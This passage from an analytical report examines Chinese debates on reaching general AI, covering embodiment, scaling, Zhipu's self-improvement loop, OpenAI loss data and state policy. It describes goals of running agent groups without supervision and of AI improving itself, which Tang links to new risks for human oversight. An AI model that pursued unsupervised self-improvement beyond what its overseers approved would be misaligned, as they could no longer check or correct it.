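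Zhang, who sells graphics chips, went on to say that the next breakthroughs would need thousands or tens of thousands of them. Parameter counts are also a rough way to measure a lag, because small models can do much more now than in 2021. His point about data is stronger, since language models could learn from the internet but there is no comparable collection of recordings of the force needed for physical tasks such as folding a wet towel. Robots also differ in their sensors, joints and data formats, so one company's recordings may be of little use to another. Xie Shaofeng, who heads a national standards committee for humanoid robots, called the result "data silos".

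Being "five years behind" would put robots in August 2026 about where language models were in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. At the same pace, robots would reach the equivalent moment in late 2027, rather than in 2031. Speakers at the conference expected large-scale use in three to eight years, depending on the job, so Poo's deadline of 2030 falls near the early end of their range.

Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich told the same conference that robots might not need so much data. His team's robots watch people slice bread or sort oranges, work out the purpose of the actions, and can then pass that understanding on to other robots. This resembles Zhu's "small data for big tasks". The usual approach, which Zhang described, starts with a model that handles images and language and trains it to produce movements as well. If this approach succeeds, robots will have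 got their intelligence largely from large models, with bodies added afterwards.

### High ability without a body

Some of the dispute over whether general AI needs a body comes from different definitions of general AI. It is undisputed that a system would need hands if it had to do physical jobs such as repairing a sink. The disagreement is over whether a machine that only has to do most of the mental work a person can do could learn to think without having handled physical objects.

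The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can succeed without a body in at least one field. The systems that proved the local smoothing conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis had no physical experience of the world. A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that mathematics is the most favourable case for a mind without a body, and that common sense about objects and people is a harder test. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a little closer to that test, and they support Huang's view as much as they weaken it. They suggest that acting and observing the results matters, but also that a system can do this in a grid of coloured squares.

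Human development also suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on moving around and handling objects. Children with a form of spinal muscular atrophy that prevents them from ever walking generally develop normal intelligence. They differ from a model trained only on text, though, because they can see and hear, and the people around them respond to what they do.

The claim that general AI must work like a brain has fared worse. The strongest systems of late 2026 use artificial neurons that don't spike, learn through backpropagation, and have nothing like a brain's variety of cell types. Researchers have not shown that any of these differences explains what the systems still lack. Xu and Poo's argument about energy still stands, because it never depended on large models being incapable.

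Some evidence suggests that large models have become more brain-like without anyone copying the brain. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* compared language models' internal activity with brain recordings of people listening to a story, and found that bigger models predicted the brain activity better. This doesn't show that models and brains work by the same mechanism. But if general intelligence requires some likeness to the brain, part of that likeness may come from training on human language rather than from deliberate design.

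## Researchers and companies that expect large models to lead to general AI

Most of the people who build China's large models expect to reach general AI from the models they already have, without starting again with a robot's body or a copy of the brain. Few of them, though, say that more parameters and more text will be enough. The builders have a larger financial stake in their forecasts than the academic critics do, since nearly all of them sell models, rent out computing power or invest in companies that do.

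Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. He has changed his forecast about general AI as his company's models have improved.

### Tang Jie's changing forecast

In Hannas and colleagues' January 2025 review, Tang said that scaling still had a long way to go but did not guarantee general AI. This view is a version of the component claim.

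A year later he was more concerned about the cost. On 10 January 2026 he spoke at AGI-Next, a summit of leading Chinese model builders. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he agreed that increasing training data from 10 terabytes to 30 or 100 would still improve a model. But he asked what $1 billion or $2 billion spent that way would buy, and called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. He proposed judging developers by "Intelligence Efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources. He also predicted a change of paradigm during 2026, which might come from memory, from handling several kinds of input, or from continual learning, in which a model learns new things in use without losing old skills.

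The scaling law implies diminishing returns, so Tang was right that each gain costs more than the last. Whether a gain is worth the cost depends on what customers will pay. At the same summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent gave a reason they might pay a lot for the best model. It might get nine of an engineer's ten daily tasks right while a weaker model gets five, and someone then has to find and fix the weaker model's five mistakes.

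A measure that rewards efficiency also suits Tang's company, which has less computing power than its American rivals. He said the same day that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed, which was awkward because investors had bought shares in his company that week.

Zhipu kept enlarging its models. It released GLM-5 in February with 744 billion parameters, twice as many as GLM-4.5, and trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to BestHub's *Inside GLM-5*. The company had almost certainly planned the model before Tang spoke. But some of the engineering fits his concern with efficiency. GLM-5 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), also says that Zhipu separated two steps of reinforcement learning, generating attempts at a task and learning from them. Training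 can then continue while the slowest attempts finish, when chips might otherwise stand idle.

Zhipu's later releases relied less on size. Constellation Research reported that the company attributed every improvement in GLM-5.3 to training after the first stage. GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November, runs a block of its layers twice with the same parameters, so the network does more computation without growing. Zhipu compares this 750-billion-parameter model with others of 2 to 3 trillion, but Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the company released no benchmark scores for it.

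By July 2026 Tang no longer thought that general AI had to wait for a new paradigm. In a letter to Zhipu's staff and partners dated 11 July, he wrote that memory, continual learning and a model's ability to judge its own work had once seemed to need a paradigm change, but that these problems were gradually disappearing. He said that long context windows, combined with searches of stored documents, were coming close to memory, that more frequent new models were coming close to continual learning, and that the leading models were beginning to judge their own work.

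Tang has changed his mind, and some of his reasons are stronger than others. In January he called it inefficient to retrain a model and repeat its reinforcement learning every time, but six months later he described much the same practice as nearly a substitute for continual learning. Frequent releases keep a model's general knowledge up to date, but they don't teach it a particular customer's business. An assistant on a hospital ward could learn the ward's routines only from a new release, and only if the developer had included them. Tang also plans a new memory architecture that would let a model learn, work and remember throughout a project, which suggests that long context windows haven't yet solved the problem.

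In his letter, Tang lists three goals still to be achieved: completing tasks that take weeks, months or even years, running groups of agents around the clock without supervision, and building systems that improve themselves. An agent here is a program in which a model takes actions, such as editing files, and receives the results. Tang expects models to improve themselves by writing their own code, producing their own training data and training themselves. This would use more computing power but save human time, which he considers scarcer.

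Tang's goal is more demanding than general AI in the usual sense. He defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, not the intelligence of one genius, and his only test is whether it can create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Almost nobody alive would pass this test, and a machine that could do most human mental work might still fail it. If Tang's forecast comes true, general AI in the usual sense will probably have arrived earlier.

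Tang supports the forecast with an argument from *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence. If the number of running AGI systems grew tenfold each year, it would reach 100 million after five years, which implies about 1,000 at the start. These systems would freely copy what they learned to one another, so Tang concludes that the group would amount to a superintelligence even if no single system ever surpassed a human. But the calculation assumes that human-level systems already exist, so it isn't evidence that large models can reach that level.

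Zhipu's market value had risen tenfold since its listing and passed a trillion Hong Kong dollars in June. Tang was announcing two years of heavy spending that was not aimed at quick revenue. Shareholders have little reason to accept that unless they believe AGI is within reach, so he had a strong incentive to tell them it was.

### A model that speeds up its own servers

On 17 September, Tang announced that Zhipu had built the smallest possible loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. He added that the company was still far from the full version, according to ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). This was more modest than his July letter, in which he had written that AI training AI had already taken shape.

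Zhipu needed to run a model called GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. The chips were short of memory and slow to exchange data with each other. Some of the software they needed did not exist, and engineers often had to guess what the documentation left out. Zhipu gave part of the work to an agent that ran on the related model GLM-5.3.

Tang says the agent often got stuck because it couldn't identify why something had got worse, but rarely because it couldn't write the code. A 20% drop in throughput, the amount of text the cluster handles per second, doesn't show where the problem is, and each full test took hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built what they call dense feedback, a set of small tests that the agent could run at any time. Some checked whether a calculation was correct, some measured where the time went, and others compared options to find which worked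 best under which conditions. Each test had to take little time and computing power, cover one specific part of the system, and give an objective result.

With these tests in place, the loop ran as follows:

1. Engineers set the goal and built the tests.
2. The agent used the tests to find a likely cause of a fault or delay.
3. It changed the code and tested the change.
4. It used the result to decide what to try next.
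5. Engineers reviewed every high-risk change.
6. The faster system ran GLM-5.3-Flash for users.

Wallstreetcn's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* describes three of the agent's repairs:

| Problem | Cause the agent found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations on long texts drifted away from the right values | Rounding errors built up as the system merged partial results | An open-source project, Flash Linear Attention, accepted the fix |
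| Transfers of stored data held up other work | One piece of code never released a lock that the transfers were waiting for | Extra time fell from over 30% to under 1% |
| A small program used in generating text ran slowly | It repeated the same calculation four times | The program ran 1.71 times as fast |

The Paper's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reports that throughput roughly tripled in less than two weeks and that the cost per token came close to that of mainstream Nvidia chips. The model then handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days on two public platforms under the name Ox-Alpha, which hid its maker.

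The three repairs cannot account for the whole gain. One removed a 30% delay, which makes a system about 1.3 times as fast. Another made one small program 1.71 times as fast, but even if that gain had applied to the whole system, the two together would have made it only 2.2 times as fast. The third, a rounding fix, improved accuracy, not speed. Zhipu's team also made other changes, such as storing some numbers less precisely and recalculating results instead of keeping them in memory. Yicai reported that the agent did most of the work, while Wallstreetcn reported that it helped analyse delays, proposed improvements and made some of the code changes.

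A threefold gain is also easier to achieve from a poor start, and this one is measured against the first version that ran on unfamiliar chips with missing software. Zhipu itself says the gain brought the cluster roughly level with what Nvidia's customers already had.

The faster infrastructure lets GLM-5.3-Flash answer about three times as many questions in the same time, but apart from the repaired rounding errors, the model's parameters and abilities are unchanged. The agent that improved the servers ran on GLM-5.3, not GLM-5.3-Flash. To complete the loop, the savings would have to produce a better GLM-5.3, which would then find further improvements.

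That could happen, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, and more efficient generation allows more of them. DeepMind's scaling formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit for the first stage of training. Tripling the computation, if it is divided optimally between parameters and text, removes about 15% of the error that training can eliminate. But a developer cannot keep tripling efficiency, because no software can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. For the improvement to keep compounding, the agent would have to find better ways to train models, not just faster ways to run them.

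Zhipu has another loop that does affect training, and therefore what the next model can do. For GLM-5.3, agents built practice environments modelled on real software projects and wrote programming exercises for them, and a separate "judge agent" checked that each exercise was solvable, according to SiliconANGLE. Tang hopes to combine the two loops by having the agent's successors practise on engineering tasks it has completed.

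People still decide what counts as an improvement and which risky changes to allow, and the GLM team says its system cannot yet design and train the next model by itself. American companies have gone further. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. It also reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed ideas about the first stage of training.

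The week before Tang's announcement, Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked about 20 billion (60%) for recursive self-improvement. Tang therefore needed early evidence that the idea worked. In November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, though one with new risks for human oversight.

### What other speakers at AGI-Next thought was missing

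In January, the moderator asked the speakers what would follow pretraining and reinforcement learning, and suggested "self-learning". They broadly agreed but meant different things by the term.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to lead Tencent's work on models, said self-learning had already begun. For example, he said, the coding company Cursor was retraining on its users' data every few hours. He thought researchers lacked a clear idea of the goal. They knew what success in reinforcement learning looked like, such as a solved mathematics problem, but nobody had said what a self-learning system should be able to do. The goal might be a program that reliably makes money on the stock market, or one that settles an old scientific question.

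Yao makes a good point about testing, since a claim of self-learning means little until someone specifies what would count as success. He expected gradual change, not a missing ingredient that would suddenly produce general AI. For work in business, he recommended doing pretraining and later training well. In June, he compared the state of AI to that of personal computers in the 1970s and saw great opportunities in embodied intelligence (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). He also said that the second half of the race was just starting, which suited him because critics had accused Tencent of being slow.

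Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought developers were still using far too little computing power for reinforcement learning. He also wanted models to act in response to their environment, without waiting for a person's instruction. He expected models to solve tasks on a screen within the year, and thought agents with bodies would be the focus of the following three to five years. An agent working on new medicines, for example, can run simulations but needs a robot to carry out the experiments and report the results. Lin's view is close to Huang Tiejun's, except that Lin would add a body to a large model instead of developing embodied AI as a separate route.

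He said American companies had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese companies and used much of it for research into the next generation, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve customers. He put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years at 20%, and called that estimate optimistic.

The most basic doubts came from Yang Qiang, an academic known for federated learning, a way to train one model on data held in many places without pooling it. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that models cannot prove their own correctness, so hallucinations might never disappear. He also warned that errors compound when agents work in a chain. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

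The arithmetic is right, but agents can check their work along the way, as Zhipu's agent did with its small tests. The appeal to Gödel is weaker. His theorem says that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and people can't prove their own reliability either. That limit doesn't force a model to state falsehoods, because it can decline to answer or use an outside program to check.

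Yang also thinks agents will become truly intelligent only when the model sets the goal and breaks it into steps, both of which people do now. Song-Chun Zhu sets a similar requirement, but Yang expects large models to meet it by observing how people work.

### The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, which might take two, five or ten years. He said DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, models that handle more than text, and language itself. He compared mathematics and code to Go, because a program can verify the results, so a system might reach a high level by teaching itself. He thought AGI might also require contact with the real world, and said even his own staff disagreed about how to reach it.

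This is a tentative version of the component claim. Liang's comparison with Go also proved apt, since AI made its most dramatic advances of the next two years in mathematics. His hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek at the time, so he had less need than most founders to impress outside investors.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), called AGI a certainty at the company's cloud conference on 24 September 2025. He described it as only a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal. In his account, AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts by itself using tools, and finally improves itself until it surpasses people. He said that to reach the last stage, it must learn from raw data about the physical world as well as from what people have written down. So despite his certainty, Wu also sees large models as only one component of what is needed. Alibaba had committed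 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud computing and AI, and it sells the computing power that superintelligence would need in large amounts.

Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, came closer to saying that large models are enough to reach general AI. In interviews in early 2024 he treated the scaling law as a first principle, by which he meant that developers needed a sufficiently general method that kept improving with more computation. This did not commit him to adding parameters and text, and by November 2024 he still believed in scale but wanted to scale a different method. He expected pretraining to have room for another half to full generation of models, and said reinforcement learning would matter most after that.

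### Whether most companies should pursue scale

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, expressed that belief with fewer reservations at a panel in Beijing in March 2024 with Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* Zhang said that people who thought the route would soon reach its limits were "not real practitioners", and that anyone doing the work would believe in the scaling law. When the moderator asked about the view that large models are only one piece of the AGI puzzle, Zhang replied that a philosopher must have said that.

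Practitioners see evidence that outsiders don't, but they agree with each other partly because people who doubt an approach seldom choose to spend their careers on it. Zhang had also worked since 2017 for a venture capital firm that had invested in ByteDance.

Li agreed that nobody had yet seen the limits of scaling and called large models "an important way to AGI". He doubted that they could supply creativity, emotion and free will, and hoped that future systems would borrow more from the brain. This again treats large models as one component of general AI, although the qualities he added go beyond the usual definition, since a machine could do most human mental work without feeling anything. Li also said that AI could basically do any task that people could define and evaluate, and predicted that it would prove mathematical theorems, which it now does.

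Their sharpest disagreement was about business. Li argued that a small model built for one job might score 90 points, the same as GPT-4, at much lower cost. Zhang said that each new release from OpenAI put some companies out of business, and that ChatGPT had killed off "all kinds of translation software". Both can be right, because a large model can replace a specialist product when it is better or more convenient, while the specialist keeps customers who need the same question answered cheaply and very often. Neither outcome is strong evidence about whether large models lead to general AI.

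Xue Lan, who was also on the panel, worried that everyone had settled on one design too early. He pointed out that electric cars once competed with petrol cars, then lost to them for decades before returning. Li replied that other designs looked good at small sizes, but none had beaten the transformer when researchers scaled them up.

In a speech in late 2025, Sun Maosong, the executive vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI, advised a few exceptionally well-funded teams to follow the international frontier and most companies to concentrate on particular uses, as reported by Sharma in *Tsinghua's Sun Maosong*. He said that any information system tends to reach a plateau, but that new abilities can emerge as models grow and break through it, and nobody can predict when. China could fall a generation behind if it stopped scaling and a new ability emerged abroad, but it would lose the money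 it had spent if everyone scaled and nothing emerged.

Sun illustrated the cost with OpenAI's plan to expand its computing capacity from about 2 gigawatts to 250 by 2033, which he said might cost $10 trillion and require the output of at least 250 nuclear reactors. His advice makes sense even to someone who thinks scaling will probably work, because a small company gains nothing by starting a scaling effort it can't afford to complete.

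Sun was much more hopeful about text than about robots. Text is a sequence of separate words with fairly clear meanings, so predicting the next one works very well, but a black patch in a picture could be part of a coat, the corner of a desk or a swarm of ants. He doubted that the same method would carry over to a world with three dimensions and time, and thought humanoid robots could not possibly manage complex tasks in open surroundings within five years. He also expected that AI would soon be able to pass any exam with standard answers. At the time, the best models scored 30% or 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

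### Diminishing returns and OpenAI's loss figures

Tang and Sun both warned of diminishing returns just before OpenAI's models began to improve faster at predicting text. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that already comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. His view is close to the sufficiency claim, and he is far more direct than most Chinese company leaders have been.

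In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same computer code from OpenAI's files. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then from February at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

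According to Huxiu, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began producing a series of new results on open mathematical problems when their loss had fallen to about 0.76. That improvement would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but would take less than one at the new rate.

The scaling law predicts smaller gains each year from steady growth in computation, so a steeper fall needs faster growth in computation, better methods or better data.

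A less dramatic explanation may be that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training. If the company was catching up, the new pace may not last. Mowshowitz also reports a concern, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data.

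On either explanation, Tang's warning looked reasonable when he gave it in January 2026. Pretraining at OpenAI, the best-known American company, had delivered little for years. The trend changed a month later, so anyone who took the warning to mean that pretraining was nearly exhausted was wrong. But Tang had said only that the gains might not justify their cost. OpenAI's figures show how the loss changed over time but don't show how much each improvement cost, and a company with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power could be unable to achieve the same improvement.

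A lower loss also does not measure everything that makes a model more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

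Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration in three of its four measures of ability, around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Two broad measures of ability have not shown the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

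Pachocki could answer that o3's extra ability was already present in its base model and that reinforcement learning only brought it out. Tang's plans depend on reinforcement learning doing more than that, because he wants models to practise in environments built by other models and to learn things no person has written down. If a developer stopped improving its base model but kept adding reinforcement learning, progress should slow on Pachocki's view once training had drawn out what the base model contained, but it could continue on Tang's.

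## What officials and government plans say about the route to general AI

China's national plans leave open whether large models lead to general AI. The government funds large models but also names other routes, and it sets no date for reaching general AI. Most of its statements on general AI are half a sentence or less, yet foreign analysts have based large claims on them, so the exact Chinese wording matters.

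### One phrase in the 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. According to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, China used this plan to announce that it intended to create broadly capable AI (AGI).

The State Council's 2017 AI plan is thin evidence of early official interest in general AI. The term 通用人工智能 appears once in the Chinese text, in the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, at the end of a list of research topics on big data. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, translates the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The grammar allows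 either a theory of general AI or a general theory of AI. The same box in the plan also uses 通用 for all-purpose computing methods in swarm intelligence, which slightly favours DigiChina's reading. Johnson cites the phrase as proof of an early interest in AGI, but also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

Even in Johnson's translation, the phrase commits the state only to studying a theory, one of dozens of research topics. It also refers to "data-driven" general AI, which is nearly the opposite of what Song-Chun Zhu wants. The plan's goals for 2030 include breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but not general AI. Its boldest aim is for hybrid systems whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level, and some of the research listed under that heading keeps a person in the loop.

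Two less famous provisions of the State Council's plan matter more for the choice of route. The State Council promised to support highly original research on which experts disagree. It also gave companies the main role in choosing technical routes, so Chinese companies were making a choice the plan had left to them when they rushed into large models after ChatGPT.

### Beijing's "new paths"

The Politburo explicitly discussed AGI in April 2023, according to *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Sinolytics. The official readout called for attention both to developing general AI (通用人工智能) and to preventing risks. A month later, Beijing's city government issued 21 measures to promote general AI.

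An English summary from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) shows that the city's measures gave more attention to large models than to other routes. The first six measures concern computing power and data, which large models need in huge quantities. Measures 7 to 10 cover the models themselves: training algorithms, data-preparation tools, evaluation platforms, and basic software and hardware. Only measure 11 concerns "new paths": general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. The remaining ten cover applications and supervision.

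The city also used the term in two senses. In the summary, "AGI technologies" already have practical applications in medicine, finance and city management. Nobody had a general AI in 2023, so here the term must mean large models and similar software. In item 11, however, the city is looking for a route to general AI itself.

According to Hannas and colleagues, item 11 also calls for a unified theoretical framework, standards for rating and testing, and programming languages. Zhu's institute, BIGAI, has produced one of each: the CUV framework, the Tong Test and TongPL. The city had supported BIGAI's founding in 2020, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence, although it doesn't prove that Zhu helped write the item.

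Other local governments used the term even more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui each held a "general AI" competition for practical applications, and Anhui offered subsidies to some winners who moved their projects there. These competitions look like ordinary efforts to attract businesses under a fashionable name, though Johnson counts both as steps in AGI's rise from a distant prospect to a policy goal.

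### Wu Zhaohui and the plans for robots

On 24 March 2024 Wu Zhaohui told the China Development Forum in Beijing that China should explore general AI by several routes. He was then vice minister of science and technology, according to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the forum. Hannas and colleagues identify him as a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but he was appointed to that post only in April. His ministry post gives the statement more weight as policy, because the State Council had put the ministry in charge of the 2017 plan's main research project.

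Wu's examples were embodied intelligence, groups of cooperating agents, systems that combine or enhance human and machine abilities, and machines that make their own decisions. All but embodied intelligence were already in the 2017 plan. Because he was mostly repeating a list older than ChatGPT, his speech is weak evidence that officials had lost faith in large models. He also expected large and small models to work together, and said the government had always treated combining AI with the economy as an important goal.

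The following month Haidian, a Beijing district with 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI. The plan's definition of embodied AI, which Hannas and colleagues quote, requires a machine to perceive its surroundings and interact with them in real time. A good warehouse robot would meet this definition, which doesn't mention general AI.

The city went further in its plan for 2025 to 2027. Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* opens by calling embodied intelligence an important technical route to general AI (通用人工智能). Its targets are industrial, though, and the city could meet them all without getting any closer to general AI. They are at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale uses by 2027, with total production above 10,000 units.

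One task in the city's plan is to develop a large model to serve as a robot's "brain", according to the commission's drafting note, *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*. The city therefore did not treat robots as a substitute for large models, which fits the claim that large models are one component of general AI.

### "AI Plus" and the five-year plan

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about getting people and companies to use AI. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also calls for supporting several technical routes and new model architectures, without identifying the most promising one.

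Johnson argues that the policy made AGI a long-term national goal, but none of the passages he quotes contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. They deal with agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, which he calls "AGI-adjacent". He draws a similar conclusion from a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, MIIT, where officials wanted to coordinate 通用大模型 with large models for particular industries. In that context, 通用 only means general-purpose, as in a model that answers questions on any subject rather than one built for steel mills.

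The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does use the term, and its wording closely follows two earlier statements:

| Date | Source | Chinese wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing's item 11 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Explore new routes to general AI |
| March 2024 | Wu Zhaohui | 多路径地探索通用人工智能发展 | Explore the development of general AI by several routes |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore routes for developing general AI |

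This history suggests that the more demanding sense of 通用人工智能 fits the plan better than "software with many uses", though the translation is disputed. China would hardly need to look for a route to such software in 2026, when its companies were already selling it.

But the commitment is weak, because "explore" sets no deadline, budget or standard of success. Chinese nouns have no plural ending, so 路径 could mean one route or several, and the planners left out the character 多 ("several") that Wu had used. A ministry could comply by funding larger models, spiking networks, Zhu's simulated child or all three.

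### Doubts about waste and doubts about the technology

Some official criticism of the AI boom is about the technology, but much of it is about money. Fu groups both under AI scepticism, although they lead to different policies.

In April 2025 Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, called large models overhyped and said they still had a considerable way to go before they could serve as production tools. Sun was judging their usefulness at the time, not whether they could ever lead to general AI. That judgement soon became dated, because by September 2026 Zhipu was using an agent to repair its own server software.

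Xi Jinping's best-known question on the subject came in July 2025, when he told a national conference on cities that local governments always proposed the same projects: new energy vehicles, computing power and AI. "Should every province in the country really be developing in these directions?" he asked. He was objecting to the waste of dozens of governments building the same thing. He wasn't questioning whether the technologies worked, since his list included electric cars, which plainly work and which China makes more of than any other country.

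Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the same objection and warned that duplicated projects could leave behind overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, blamed local tax breaks and direct investment. But the provinces have their own reasons for joining in. Guangxi had little part in the AI industry, but its Party secretary said the province "cannot be absent" from AI.

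Officials who worry about duplication will want fewer projects, probably in the places with the best engineers and chips, and this could even speed up work on large models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2023 that developers should build on a few large models instead of repeatedly making new ones. This would suit Baidu, which already had one. Officials who think large models may be a dead end have a reason to fund more kinds of research instead. We therefore can't tell from Xi's question which route he expects to work.

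### Why the state might back several routes

The most obvious motive is scientific caution. If nobody knows which approach will produce general AI, a government that pays for several is less likely to miss the one that works. Hannas and colleagues think this gives China an advantage over the United States, where they say large models have crowded out other research. They compare it with China's early investment in solar panels, which now gives the country at least 75% of world production.

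The comparison is weak because engineers already knew how to make a solar panel when China decided to make them cheaply in vast numbers, but no one knows how to build a general AI out of spiking neurons. Fu cites the solar industry as an example of redundant projects and overcapacity.

A shortage of chips may be another motive, since a route to general AI that needed less computing power would appeal to Beijing. Sinolytics considers advanced chips China's greatest vulnerability in AI, because American export controls make them hard to buy. But the State Council was already backing brain-inspired and swarm intelligence in 2017, five years before the United States imposed its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. The shortage therefore doesn't explain why officials first chose these routes, though it may explain why they still like them. It is also a poor reason to favor robots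 if Zhang Jianzhong is right that progress in robotics will need a great many chips too.

Beijing's science commission gives a more practical reason in its drafting note. It argues that China could lead in embodied AI because it has strong supply chains and many places to use the machines. This is better evidence of motive than most, because the officials who wrote the plan gave this reason themselves when explaining it. The prospect of leading would also give them a reason to support robots even if robots contributed nothing to general AI.

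The 2017 plan has eight headings under "basic theories", which run from big data to quantum computing. The list may also be so broad partly because a national plan has to satisfy many ministries, institutes and universities, and listing everyone's field is easier than choosing between them.

### Zhu as a political adviser

Zhu wants China to pursue several routes at once. He sits on the national committee of the CPPCC, which can advise the government but not make decisions. In January 2025 he told Yuan that in the American "narrative", data, computing power and chips are barriers other countries can't overcome. In his view, this narrative discourages investment elsewhere and draws capital to the United States. He wanted China to reform how it evaluates and rewards research, and to adopt a strategy like that of the board game Go, in which the overall position matters more than isolated victories.

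This is a welcome message for a government that can't buy enough of the best chips. But the idea that computing power matters can be correct even if American companies profit from it.

The state has given Zhu substantial support. BIGAI had backing from the science and education ministries as well as the city, and in 2023 it set up a national key laboratory with Peking University. Beijing's government mentioned his agent TongTong in its 2024 work report, according to the profile published by World Robot Conference. Zhu still seems to think he is losing the argument. In April 2025 he complained that public attention to large models had pushed basic research to the margins, and called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" in Fu's translation. His complaint suggests that his approach has not become national policy.

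### Built-in values and the Party

Hannas and colleagues suggest a political reason for the leadership to like Zhu's approach. They argue that large models are hard to censor because nobody can fully inspect how the models produce answers. Developers can train a model to avoid certain statements, but can't be sure how it will answer a new question. Zhu proposes an agent that acts on values built into its design. If the Party could choose those values, it could have a general AI that "reinforces State ideology, potentially forever".

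This argument is based on accurate facts. The state supports BIGAI, Zhu wants machines with values of their own, and Chinese regulators control what chatbots may say. Zhu has also linked values to public trust, saying in 2023 that the safe use of large models in areas important to the economy and daily life would depend on whether they could understand human values.

Hannas and colleagues infer the leadership's motives from these facts. They quote no official who prefers Zhu's approach because it would be easier to control. They first call the idea "likely", but by the end they write, without that qualification, that Zhu's proposal addresses a fear among China's rulers that large models will subvert the political system. Their main evidence for this fear is that the government regulated chatbots early, but it would also have done so if it simply wanted to censor them as it censors websites.

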